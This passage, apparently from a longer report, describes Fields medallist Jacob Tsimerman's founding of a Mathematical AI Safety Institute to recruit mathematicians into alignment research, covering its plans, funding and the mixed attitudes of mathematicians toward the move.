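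### Recruiting mathematicians

Most fellowships recruit people one at a time, but in September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman set out to bring in members of a whole profession. He had won the Fields Medal in July for work in number theory, and announced at the press conference that he would join OpenAI's safety team. The next day he told Understanding AI, for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that he was trying to "direct people into AI safety as much as I can" because the prize had brought him publicity. At the time he thought an AI laboratory was the best place to work on the problem, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. About six weeks later he chose to found a separate organisation instead.

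He founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher at Berkeley. News of the institute came out on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so the alarm that followed did not prompt its founding, though it may have helped the institute recruit.

Tsimerman's reasoning resembles Wentworth's case for physicists. He says that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable trying to build something before they know the answers. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he gives the example of a trained network, which is a huge pile of numbers. Somebody has to work out from those numbers what the system has learned and how it makes decisions.

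The institute plans to work much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and visiting lecturers. It will first teach its recruits the existing theory. It will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, near the companies and most of the safety organisations. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the institute for a semester.

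A semester away makes it easier to try a new field, because a professor can keep her job, her students and most of her reputation while she finds out whether she has anything to contribute. It also makes it easy for her to return to her old work afterwards. If the institute reaches its upper target of 100 people in September 2027, they would equal about a sixth of the field's present technical staff. If each cost $300,000 a year, 100 people would cost $30 million a year, three times the institute's initial $10 million grant. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute is looking for more funders and is also hiring computer scientists and physicists.

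It is uncertain whether mathematicians want to move into alignment research. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic recalls that colleagues used to stare in disbelief at the argument of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. In 2026 they still stared, but then asked what they should do. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* attributes the mood mostly to fear for their jobs, as AI systems prove results that might have made a mathematician's career. But Understanding AI's reporter, who talked to more than 20 mathematicians at their main international congress, found many of them optimistic about their own work. Yu Deng, another of that year's Fields medallists, expected AI to handle technical details while people supplied the ideas. One professor thought younger mathematicians were generally more anxious, and they also have less to lose by leaving.

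The first conversation can be hard, as the Alignment Research Center has found. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa* relays a New York Times account of a talk by Mike Winer, a physicist who gave up a promising career to join the centre in 2024. He filled a whiteboard with equations for visiting mathematicians from Berkeley and asked whether any of it made sense. They looked at him in silence. He started again by explaining why he was worried, and a visiting postdoctoral researcher in statistics admitted that AI systems were solving problems in hours that he had expected to spend years on. Winer said he had been through that too, but was much more worried that everyone he knew would die.

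This was only one meeting, but it suggests that recruits from mathematics need something different from what the machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's study needed. Technical material didn't draw these visitors in, perhaps because they didn't yet know what it was for. Their own experience of being overtaken by a machine did more to start the conversation. The centre has only eight employees, so it can't hold many such conversations and also do its research.

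Tsimerman's own forecast complicates his plan. Astral Codex Ten recommended alignment to mathematicians partly as work that nobody can automate. Tsimerman expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do very soon, and he doubts that inventing new theories will be an exception. If he is right, his recruits may have only a year or two before AI systems can do most of their new work too. He does treat the work as a race. The institute will publish lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would be too slow, and he says it would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem before it opened.

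Mathematicians can often check a proof without a journal's help, so skipping peer review is less dangerous here than in most experimental work. But checking a proof doesn't show whether its assumptions hold for a real AI system. Someone who has trained large models may notice a bad assumption that thirty number theorists would accept, so the institute's plan to work with OpenAI and other laboratories has practical value.

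No public count of the institute's hires or applicants appears to exist yet. The number who arrive in January will show whether a famous colleague and a salary can get mathematicians to move to a new city. Counting how many still work on alignment a year after their semester ends will be a much better test of steering, especially if the institute also tracks the people it wanted but couldn't afford.
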